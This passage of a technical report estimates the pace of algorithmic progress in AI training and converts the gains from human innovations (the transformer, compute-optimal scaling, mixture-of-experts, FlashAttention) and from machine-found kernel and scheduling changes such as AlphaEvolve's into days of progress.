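The contribution of computation is hard to estimate because computation and methods improved together. Later models are usually both larger and better designed, so the data contain few cases where only one changed. In a forum discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one participant in the work said that models trained with an unusual amount of computation for their year would help the analysis considerably. Training such models for this purpose would not fully solve the problem, because techniques meant for large models often do worse than older ones at small scale.

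Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, makes the more specific criticism that the 2024 formula treats all developers in a given year as equally good. Some have better methods than others, and developers take this into account when choosing how much data and computation to use. If those with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the gains from their methods to data and so underestimates algorithmic progress. But a developer with much better methods might need less data to stay ahead, in which case the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

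Some evidence suggests that the error makes progress look too fast. In controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same and only the amount of data changes, the exponent β is about 0.37, compared with 0.040 in the fit. The rate b is the yearly term divided by β, so a β that is nine times too small makes b nine times too large. If the experimental value applied to the fit, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and progress would be only 12% a year.

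Whitfill also simulated the bias, using the real dates and data set sizes and assuming that data efficiency truly grew 45% a year. The estimated rate fell to 16.5% when the correlation between data and methods was 0.5, and rose to 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much the simulation assumes developers differ.

Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed that their exponents were small and attributed this to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known training computation used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. In that range, formulas with small and larger exponents fit about equally well, so the small exponents could still be wrong. In his later essay, Anson Ho concedes that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

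The newer studies deal with part of the problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues take k from models with the same recipe, so differences between developers can't distort it, and they still get a central estimate of 6x. But they use only twelve models and must assume that other developers' models respond to computation in the same way. Mertens and colleagues allow for lasting differences between developers. Even so, among models from one developer, after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A developer could well decide how much computation to use on a model after seeing how good its recipe is, which is the kind of choice Whitfill worries about.

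Whitfill suggests that experiments are the better remedy, because researchers can change the method and the amount of computation separately. The main attempt, by Gundlach and colleagues, found lower rates than most of the studies above. Cunningham and colleagues summarize them as 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x a year at frontier scale.

### Better data or better algorithms

The progress left after accounting for computation also includes better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He counts few major improvements in recent years that were truly algorithmic. The main one is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, together with an added stage of training between the bulk text and post-training, and both rely heavily on the right data.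 He considers changes such as finer-grained experts or a newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) minor compared with better data. He therefore thinks it is misleading to call all of the remaining progress "algorithmic".

A rate of 10x a year is hard to explain by model design alone. Anson Ho observes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, which at that rate would imply close to a million-fold gain, yet their designs are not radically different. Over the same years, developers moved from training on lightly filtered web pages to training on carefully processed text, much of it written by other models.

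Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, which was distilled from BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training computation. This 33-fold saving excludes the computation used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a direct test at small scale. The researchers combined model recipes from different years, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, with data sets from different years. The oldest data set, from 2019, had about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The newest contained text from across the web that a trained classifier had picked as likely to improve a model. Better data accounted for most of the gain, but the researchers call it naive to conclude from this that work on models was much less important.

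Ho and colleagues said from the start that their method can't separate better data from better use of data. Anson Ho writes in his essay that he now thinks data probably explains most of the gains, but he is not sure the figures support this, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, excluded distilled models. Developers can choose training data that resemble benchmark questions, which probably raises scores more than it lowers the loss on ordinary text. This would help explain why estimates of progress based on benchmarks tend to be higher than those based on loss.

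Comparing machine-found gains with total progress requires deciding what the total should include. Faster kernels and better data both count toward overall progress, but it may be fairer to compare a machine-found change to a model's design with human changes of the same kind. Suppose methods and data together improved threefold a year, and data supplied half of this on a log scale. Methods alone would then have improved by the square root of 3, or 1.73x a year, and any gain from a new method would equal twice as many days of methods progress as of overall progress.

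### The rates side by side

None of these studies had access to the companies' own records. Cunningham and colleagues say that the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the labs is one of the biggest unknowns, and that outside estimates of training compute have been uncertain for models since 2024. Researchers are unlikely to agree on a single rate until the companies publish more.

A 1% efficiency gain is worth 3.63 ÷ ln(yearly factor) days of algorithmic progress, where the yearly factor is how many times more efficient algorithms become each year. Because the formula uses the factor's logarithm, the number of days varies much less than the factor does. Across Anson Ho's whole interval, a 1% gain is worth from 5.2 days at 2x a year to 0.9 days at 50x. In Whitfill's worst case, 12% a year, it would be worth about 33 days.

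| Source | Yearly factor | Interval or range | What it covers | Days of progress in a 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | not available | Matching AlexNet on images, from 2012 | 7.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7, often rounded to 3 | 1.8 to 6.3; later 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training of language models, by loss, 2012 to 2023 | 3.7, or 3.3 at 3x |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5, converted from 7.5 over 19.5 months | not available | Gains shared by all developers, by benchmark score, 2022 to 2025 | 2.9 |
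| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | Mostly pre-training, by combined benchmarks, most capable models | 2.0 |
| Anson Ho | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | All training, including post-training; a personal best guess | 1.6 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (80%), around a forecast of 20 | Catch-up progress, including post-training, 2023 to 2025 | 1.3 to 0.9 |

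## What the best-known human innovations were worth

The transformer, compute-optimal scaling and mixture-of-experts all reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given loss, while FlashAttention raises hardware utilisation. Published estimates of the transformer's gain range from 3-fold to more than 300-fold, mainly because researchers used different baselines and amounts of compute.

### The transformer

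An LSTM has to carry anything it will need later in a memory of fixed size. A transformer can look back at any earlier token directly, and it gets a lower loss from the same training computation. (The figures below count only FLOP, so they leave out the benefit of training in parallel.)

Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from the transformer using the same data as for their overall rate of progress, which covered 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM. They added a single factor to their formula that lowers the loss if the model is a transformer. The fitted reduction was 4.6%, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 7.0%. They then calculated how much computation another design would need to make up the difference. The median estimate was 7.2 times as much, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

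A loss only 4.6% lower is worth seven times the computation because, in this fit, extra computation lowers the loss very slowly. If N and D grow in the best proportion, the loss in their formula falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the fitted exponents of 0.068 and 0.040, this is C^−0.025, so matching the 4.6% reduction takes (1/0.954)^(1/0.025), or about 6.6, times the computation. Larger exponents would make the same reduction worth less, so Whitfill's doubts about these small exponents apply here too.

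Direct comparisons give higher figures. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM at about 77-fold for the amounts of computation used in 2017, and cite another estimate of 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP.

The 77-fold figure comes from experiments that Gundlach and colleagues designed for the purpose. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) separately for each design. To represent the original transformer, they trained a version without four refinements that came after 2017. They then fitted a curve through the best results at each level of computation, with the floor on the loss set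 at 1.9:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

2017-style transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^−0.089

Each doubling of computation cuts the LSTM's loss above the floor by 4.5% and the transformer's by 6.0%, so the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with scale. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable model of 2023, raises that gain from 77-fold to 352-fold.

Most of the disagreement with Ho and colleagues comes from this widening lead. Their formula gives transformers the same percentage advantage at every size, so the estimated gain rises only from 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10^25. They also used a different baseline, comparing transformers with whatever other designs researchers had published, while Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012. Finally, the formula of Ho and colleagues includes a term for the date. That term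 probably absorbs some of the transformer's benefit, because transformers are newer than most of the designs they replaced.

Neither study gives much weight to long passages of text, where transformers may have a larger advantage. Ho and colleagues did not control for passage length, and Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens.

### Compute-optimal scaling

A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues set the old rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, which put most of any increase into a larger model. With ten times the computation, a developer would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of the models Kaplan's team used, some parameters the team didn't count and one training setting it held constant. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and data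 in equal proportion, which uses less computation on parameters that there is too little data to train well.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving by putting both rules into Hoffmann's formula for the loss. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the old rule gives a model of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. In the formula, the finite model adds 0.09 to the loss and the finite data adds 0.43, so the loss is about 0.53 above the floor, mostly because of too little data. A well-balanced model reaches the same loss with 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the gain is a factor of 3.7.

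This gain also depends on scale, but less steadily than the transformer's does. The same calculation gives a 2.6-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, almost none between 10^18 and 10^19, where the two rules nearly coincide, and about 7-fold at 10^23.

Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the gain at 2- to 4-fold for the largest models of the time. The two estimates agree, but they aren't independent, because both groups relied on the results of Hoffmann and colleagues. Both also assume that developers were following Kaplan's old rule. Gundlach and colleagues note that the rule used for many models is unknown, and developers who already trained on more data than Kaplan recommended had less to gain.

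### Mixture-of-experts

Mixture-of-experts saves computation by letting developers add parameters with almost no increase in FLOP per token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this because the technique is hard to get working in very small models. They instead assumed a twofold gain based on earlier comparisons, several of which had found somewhat less.

More recent work has found much larger savings. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to measure "efficiency leverage", the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model, in which every token uses all the parameters. The gain depended mainly on the fraction of experts each token used, with smaller fractions doing better, and it also grew with the training budget.

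From these results they predicted a more than 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To check the prediction, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, which uses 0.85 billion of them for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model ended with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a range of tests, though it used about a seventh of the computation (6.1 ÷ 0.85 = 7.2).

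The technique improved between the two estimates. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate stops at 2023, when designs generally had fewer and larger experts. DeepSeekMoE, an early 2024 model that Tian and colleagues use as an example, matched a dense 7-billion-parameter model with 2.8 billion active parameters, a 2.5-fold gain. Much of the increase from 2-fold to 7-fold therefore seems to come from later refinements to the original idea.

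The gain may not always grow with scale. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) describes one earlier study in which the benefit of routing shrank as models grew, and another in which it fell sharply beyond 256 experts. The benefits also vary considerably between tasks. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), sets out conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in the formula for the loss, not the exponents. The gain would then be about the same at every size.

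No single figure can describe all these designs. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that the number of active experts, their share of the model and other design choices affect one another, and that increasing one of them can help up to a point and then hurt. The 7-fold gain is also a saving in FLOP, which can differ from the saving in chip-hours. If the mixture-of-experts model ran at 30% utilisation and the dense model at 40%, the gain in chip-hours would be 7.2 × 0.75, or 5.4-fold.

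### FlashAttention

FlashAttention raises utilisation by cutting memory traffic, and how much it helps depends on how slow the previous software was. Dao and colleagues used it to train the small version of GPT-2 on eight A100 chips in 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days for the widely used Hugging Face software and 4.7 for Megatron-LM. FlashAttention was therefore 3.5 times as fast as Hugging Face and 1.7 times as fast as Megatron-LM, and a developer could have about doubled training speed just by switching from Hugging Face to Megatron-LM. On BERT-large, FlashAttention was only 1.15 times as fast as the baseline (17.4 minutes compared with 20.0) because the record-setting baseline was already fast.

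The first version of FlashAttention reached only 25 to 40% of the A100's peak speed, according to *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023), while a well-written matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90%. The A100 does matrix multiplication 16 times as fast as other arithmetic, so Dao rearranged the calculation to use less of the slower arithmetic. He also spread the work on long passages over more of the chip's processors and divided the work within each processor so that its parts exchanged less data. The new kernel ran at 50 to 73% of peak speed, about twice as fast as the first version.

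Dao then measured the speed of whole training runs, in trillions of FLOP per second per chip:

| Model and passage length | Without FlashAttention | Version 1 | Version 2 | Gain from version 1 | Further gain from version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 | 1.33 | 1.04 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 | 2.36 | 1.29 |
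| 2.7 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 | 2.19 | 1.29 |

A kernel twice as fast made training on short passages only 4 to 8% faster. On passages four times as long, it made training 29% faster, because the work of attention grows with the square of the length and takes up more of the run. Utilisation, which is the speed divided by the A100's peak of 312 teraFLOPs per second, reaches 72% in the last row. Dao acknowledges that his FLOP count includes the half of the attention table that a language model skips, which makes the utilisation figures somewhat high for long passages but doesn't affect the speed ratios.

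The same kernel lost much of this utilisation on Nvidia's next chip, the H100. Dao measured 335 trillion FLOP per second, about a third of what the chip can do, and expected its new instructions to make the kernel another 1.5 to 2 times faster. *FlashAttention-4* explains that FlashAttention-3, the version for the H100, runs different parts of the work at the same time and gives separate groups of threads different jobs.

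*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach et al., March 2026) is for the B200 generation. According to a post about it, the B200 multiplies matrices 2.25 times as fast as the H100, but it has no more units for calculating exponentials, and its fast memory moves data no faster. Attention needs all three, so the kernel had to change again.

Multiplying the gains of all four versions would overstate how much FlashAttention has raised utilisation, because versions 3 and 4 mostly recovered efficiency that would otherwise have been lost when moving to a new chip. They were still valuable, since a developer running the old kernel on the new chip would have paid for speed it could not use.

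### What smaller changes were worth

Each of these four is famous because it worked very well. To find out what less famous changes contributed, Gundlach and colleagues ran an ablation experiment on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older alternative and compared how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
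|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each block) | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler method of rescaling | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

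All of these gains are less than 2-fold, and most are much smaller. The individual figures are rough, since other researchers have measured gains from rotary encoding ranging from 10% to 70%.

The changes were worth even less in combination than their separate gains imply. Gundlach and colleagues removed four refinements together (the rescaling, the position encoding, the activation function and the schedule) to get the 2017-style transformer. The product of the four separate gains was 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the 2017-style one. For the full step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

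Their explanation is that the parts of a modern design are suited to one another. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so comparing it with a modern engine in that car would overstate the modern engine's value. Removing one modern component from a transformer can cause the same mismatch.

How far the combined gain falls below the product is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from the fitted curves. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, they got 2.7 and 5.9. Either way, multiplying the gains reported in separate papers would overstate the total, whether humans or machines found them.

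The modern and 2017-style transformers have almost the same exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, so the four refinements seem to be worth about the same at any size, at least within the range of the experiments. AdamW's advantage over SGD also stayed roughly constant.

### Adding up a decade

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of about 76 times at the scale of the ablations. They multiply the measured gain of 7.9 by 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The trend of Ho and colleagues implies a gain of 22,000 times.

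At the scale of 2023, these innovations close most of the gap. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, compute-optimal scaling 3.7, and mixture-of-experts and the small refinements together about 2.6, for a combined factor of 3,360. This total leaves out gains from data and tokens, which the researchers considered too uncertain. On a log scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, compute-optimal scaling for 16% and everything else for 12%. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data and many changes that nobody tested could account for some of it.

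If this is right, human progress in model design was very uneven, with two large advances and many small ones. The two large advances' share of the total depends partly on what else is in it. For example, using 7 instead of 2 for mixture-of-experts would raise the total to about 11,800 and lower their share from 88% to 77%.

Scale-dependent gains also make a yearly rate harder to interpret. The computation used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. As it grows, so does the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, even in a year when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of ever-larger models with the same modern design would appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same series would show a constant 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts and no yearly progress. Part of the threefold yearly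 rate may therefore come from old inventions that help more at larger scale. If so, a new improvement makes up a larger share of the progress from new inventions than its time-equivalent suggests.

Small developers benefit much less from these innovations. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the whole decade's efficiency gain at about 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in chips over ten years.

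Small tests can therefore understate a large advance. A researcher who saw the transformer's 7.9-fold advantage in very small runs would have had little reason to expect it to grow to hundreds-fold at larger scale. Some designs might do worse than the old ones at small scale but better at large scale. People or machines that score candidate designs on small runs are likely to miss these.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

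The curves fit very well within the range of the experiments, but the 3,360 lies far outside it. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which is about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND approximation. The 2023 compute figure is 65,000 times higher.

The LSTM estimate requires an even longer extrapolation. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2017-style transformer's loss is 0.81 above the floor. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM would need (39.7/0.81)^(1/0.067), or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, to match it. This is more than a hundred million times the computation of the largest LSTM in the experiment. It is also about 1,400 times the transformer's computation, which differs from the published 1,309 only because of rounding. Dividing 1,309 by the factor of 3.7 for compute-optimal scaling gives roughly the 352 for the transformer.

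The gain falls from 1,400 to about 230 if the LSTM, rather than the transformer, is given the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. On the same two curves, a transformer would need about 1/230 of that compute to match the LSTM.

Small errors in the exponents matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% in each direction. When they kept the curves matched to the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent alone, which also makes the curves miss the measured results, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The choice of 1.9 for the floor mattered much less.

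The exponents could be off because tuning is difficult. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers but have published very little about scaling up LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues cite the precedent of SGD, which most people thought was inherently worse than Adam for transformers until a recent study found settings that made it perform nearly as well.

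The experiments support the direction of the result much better than its size. The transformer's advantage clearly grew with computation over the range they measured, and an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs. In all the variations, the transformer and compute-optimal scaling together accounted for most of the total. But the figure of 352 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The figure of 77 is safer because it requires a shorter extrapolation.

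### Two yardsticks

Judging machine-found gains only against the transformer would be unfair. Researchers publish a huge number of changes to training methods, and these four are among the few that almost everyone in the field has heard of. A typical human improvement would also look tiny next to them, so machine-found gains should be compared with typical human improvements as well.

An innovation counts as a landmark if it makes a whole training run at least twice as efficient, which equals 7.6 months of progress at the threefold yearly rate. The transformer, compute-optimal scaling and mixture-of-experts all meet this standard. FlashAttention meets it for long passages or when compared with slow software, but not for short passages when compared with software that experts had already tuned.

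AI-found gains can also be compared with ordinary published improvements. The four refinements that Gundlach and colleagues removed together gave a combined gain of 1.33x, an average of 7% each (1.33^(1/4) = 1.074), or about 24 days of progress. With the higher estimate of 2.7x for the four, the average would be 28%, or 82 days. Both averages overstate the typical published improvement, because all four changes became standard and most published changes do not.

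Kernel improvements are often smaller. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, describe a kernel that beats FlashAttention-4 on the B200 by an average of 7.3% across 24 test cases. Results ranged from a 13.0% gain for one type of calculation to a 1.5% loss for another. If attention took 20% of a training run, the whole run would be 1.4% faster, equivalent to four or five days of algorithmic progress. The result is respectable because FlashAttention is now a very strong baseline. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the major training frameworks have built it in.

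An ordinary improvement makes a whole training run about 1% to 10% more efficient, which is equivalent to 3 to 32 days of algorithmic progress. Changes such as AdamW fall between the two yardsticks. A fair comparison also has to allow for selection in the AI-found gains, because companies that run automated searches announce their best results and seldom report the rest.

The table converts each gain at threefold progress a year. Its last three rows show ordinary improvements.

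| Innovation | Compared with | Gain | Channel | Time-equivalent at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Ho and colleagues) | Other published designs | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | FLOP | 1.8 years (1.1 to 3.5) |
| Transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | LSTM, at 2017 computation | 77 | FLOP | 4.0 years |
| Transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 computation | 352 | FLOP | 5.3 years |
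| Compute-optimal scaling (Ho and colleagues) | The 2020 rule | 2 to 4 | FLOP | 7.6 to 15 months |
| Compute-optimal scaling (Gundlach and colleagues) | The 2020 rule, at 2023 computation | 3.7 | FLOP | 14 months |
| Mixture-of-experts (adopted by Gundlach and colleagues) | Dense model | 2 | FLOP | 7.6 months |
| Mixture-of-experts (Tian and colleagues) | Dense model | 7 | FLOP | 21 months |
| FlashAttention, version 1 | Record-setting BERT software | 1.15 | Utilisation | 46 days |
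| FlashAttention, version 1 | Megatron-LM, training GPT-2 | 1.7 | Utilisation | 5.8 months |
| FlashAttention, version 2 | Version 1 | 1.04 to 1.29 | Utilisation | 12 to 86 days |
| Four refinements since 2017, together | 2017-style transformer | 1.33 | FLOP | 95 days |
| One of those four, on average | 2017-style transformer | 1.07 | FLOP | 24 days |
| 7.3% faster attention kernel, if attention takes 20% of the run | FlashAttention-4 | 1.014 | Utilisation | 4.6 days |

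## What machine-found kernels and schedulers have saved

Two of AlphaEvolve's results at Google have published end-to-end figures. A kernel change shortened Gemini's training by 1%, and a scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources. These gains are at or just below the bottom of the 1% to 10% range for an ordinary human improvement. Other companies report much larger machine-found gains, up to a doubling of training speed, but they often started from software with more room for improvement.

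### AlphaEvolve's kernels

Novikov and colleagues measured the 23% average speed-up from AlphaEvolve's block-size rule against the rule that Google's engineers had designed by hand. The resulting 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a gain of 1/0.99 = 1.0101. At threefold progress a year, its time-equivalent is

365 × ln 1.0101 ÷ ln 3 = 3.3 days

The 1% is a rounded figure, so the true saving could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, or 1.7 to 5 days.

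If a 23% faster kernel shortened the run by 1%, Amdahl's law gives 0.99 = 1 − f + f/1.23, where f is the kernel's share of the original run time. Solving for f gives 0.053, or about 5%. (If "23% faster" means that the kernel took 23% less time, f is 4.3%.) Most of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so this kernel probably handled only a small part of it. If the kernel had taken no time, the run would have been 1/0.947 = 1.056 times faster, which is equivalent to 18 days of algorithmic progress.

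Doubling training efficiency, the standard for a landmark innovation, would take about 70 gains of 1%. Matching a year of threefold progress would take about 110, and matching the transformer's 77-fold gain over the LSTM would take about 430. The gap is smaller for everyday human work. The four refinements to the transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested together averaged 7% each, or 24 days of progress, seven times the kernel's contribution.

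AlphaEvolve also improved a FlashAttention kernel that Google uses to run a large transformer on GPUs. It changed code that a compiler had already generated and optimised, which engineers don't normally edit. The kernel became 32% faster ("up to" 32.5% in the announcement by Novikov and colleagues), and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs became 15% faster. Google checked each candidate against the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed the final version was correct for every possible input.

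Google has not published how much the faster kernel speeds up the whole model. If the kernel took 20% of the running time, a 32% speed-up would make the model 1/(0.8 + 0.2/1.32) = 1.051 times as fast. This gain would apply to running a finished model and would not directly shorten a training run.

In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues published an update on AlphaEvolve with several more results from Google's infrastructure, but gave no end-to-end computing figure for any of them.

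| AlphaEvolve result at Google | Published gain | End-to-end figure |
|---|---|---|
| Block-size rule for Gemini's training | Kernel 23% faster | Training time down 1% |
| Scheduling rule for data centres | Better placement of jobs | 0.7% of computing resources recovered |
| FlashAttention kernel for running a model | Up to 32.5% faster | None |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Fewer bits; saving in area and power not given | None |
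| Rules for what to keep in a cache | Two days' work instead of months; efficiency gain not given | None |
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less write amplification | None |
| Compiler strategies | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage | None |

Write amplification is the amount of data a database writes to storage for each unit a user asks it to write. Reducing it saves disk traffic and some processor time, but the 20% reduction should not be counted as a training gain, just as a 9% cut in program size should not be counted as a 9% gain in speed.

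The TPU circuit should be counted separately because it improves the hardware. In 2025, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, though Novikov and colleagues note that software used later in chip design independently found the same improvement. By 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describes one circuit as counterintuitive and efficient enough to go directly into the next generation of chips, but Google does not say how much it saves.

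### The scheduling rule

Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, first finds the machines that could run a job and then ranks them. AlphaEvolve supplied a new formula for the ranking. Let x be the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and y the same ratio for memory. The score is

score = −(x + y + x/y + y/x)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, though it also weighs other objectives. The sum x/y + y/x is smallest when x and y are equal, so the formula favours machines where the job would use up processors and memory in the same proportion. Those machines are less likely to run out of one while plenty of the other is left.

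Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, so x and y are both 0.25 and the score is −2.5. Machine B has 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free, so x is 0.5, y is 0.125 and the score is about −4.9. The job goes to A, leaving 6 cores and 24 gigabytes for later jobs. On B, it would have left 2 cores and 56 gigabytes, and much of that memory might have gone unused.

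The 0.7% figure has better support than most of this kind. Novikov and colleagues tested the formula in simulation on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and measurements across the fleet after deployment agreed with the simulator. They preferred the formula to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers can read and debug its four terms.

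A 1.007-fold gain equals 2.3 days of progress at a rate of threefold a year. Counting all of it towards AI training is generous, because the formula covers ordinary processors and memory, most of Google's machines do not train models, and its TPU jobs already have all their chips available more than 95% of the time.

If both gains apply in full to the same training run, the total is 1.0101 × 1.007 = 1.017. That equals 5.7 days of progress, or about 1.55% of a year's. At Anson Ho's best guess of 10x a year, it would be 2.7 days. In Whitfill's worst case, where methods improve by only 12% a year, the same gains would equal 55 days, or 15% of a year's progress, so they are small only if the overall rate is not very low. The two gains may also belong to different years, since the scheduling rule had been in production for more than a year by May 2025, according to the announcement by Novikov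 and colleagues.

The closest human-designed comparison is Borg's previous rule. AlphaEvolve's search started from that rule, and the 0.7% is the difference between the two. Engineers had presumably already achieved most of the gain from sensible placement, which can be large when a cluster starts without it. By the figures in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, placing a 512-chip job with the network in mind instead of at random could be worth 8 to 12 months of progress on this scale, compared with 2.3 days for AlphaEvolve's refinement of a mature rule.

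OpenAI has also used its models for scheduling, but it has not published a comparable figure. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol analysed user traffic, found imbalances between machines and tested new ways of routing requests. OpenAI says that this "dramatically reduced" the cost of running its models. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a rule that changes how the system divides up work as the load changes. BestHub's *GPT-5.5 Arrives*, a secondary source, reports that text generation became more than 20% faster, but that figure is for a rebuild of the whole system, which included much more than this rule.

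### A week's search on attention

The attention kernel for Nvidia's B200 chip is a hard test for machine search because human experts have already spent months on it. *AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026) describes how a team at Nvidia set a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the kernel for seven days without human help. The agent read the chip's manuals, edited the code, ran the tests, measured where time was going and chose what to try next, whereas in AlphaEvolve the language model proposes a change and the surrounding software does the rest. It explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 successive versions.

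For the type of attention that language models use, where each token can only draw on earlier tokens, the gains ranged from 0.4% to 3.5% over cuDNN, Nvidia's own library, and from 5.0% to 10.5% over FlashAttention-4. The headline results are the top of each range. When tokens could draw on both earlier and later ones, there was no measurable gain on shorter passages.

Chen and colleagues then tested the finished kernel on 80 combinations of batch size, passage length and attention type, most of which were not used in the search. It was 3.0% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average and was faster in 74 of the 80 cases. It was 10.0% faster than cuDNN on average and was faster in 68 cases. A developer can already pick the faster of the two older kernels for each case, so the new kernel's average gain over the best existing choice is at most 3%.

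Stashuk and colleagues reported a 7.3% gain over FlashAttention-4, but on different test cases, so the two results can't be ranked. The machine-found kernel's gain is still clearly within the range of ordinary published kernel work.

One of the agent's changes redistributed registers, the fastest storage on the B200's processors. Each processor has 2,048 units of this storage for the groups of threads that share the work. The agent's kernel had inherited FlashAttention-4's division, which gave 192 units to each of eight groups that calculate attention weights, 80 to each of four that correct the running result, and 48 to each of four others. Measurements showed that the correcting groups had run out of registers and were using slower memory, while the groups calculating attention weights had registers to spare. The agent changed the division to 184, 88 and 56, keeping the total at 2,048.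 This made two-way attention 2.1% faster and had no measurable effect on the backward-looking type.

The largest speedup that Chen and colleagues examined came from removing a check on whether the kernel needed to rescale its running result. The kernel had skipped rescaling when it wasn't needed, but the check forced threads to wait for one another, so rescaling every time was faster. The change sped up bidirectional attention by 8.1% and causal attention by 1.6%.

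Chen and colleagues give no end-to-end figure, and their kernel covers only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, so if attention takes 20% of a training run, its forward pass takes about 6.7%. A 3% faster kernel then gives

1 ÷ (1 − 0.067 + 0.067/1.03) = 1.002

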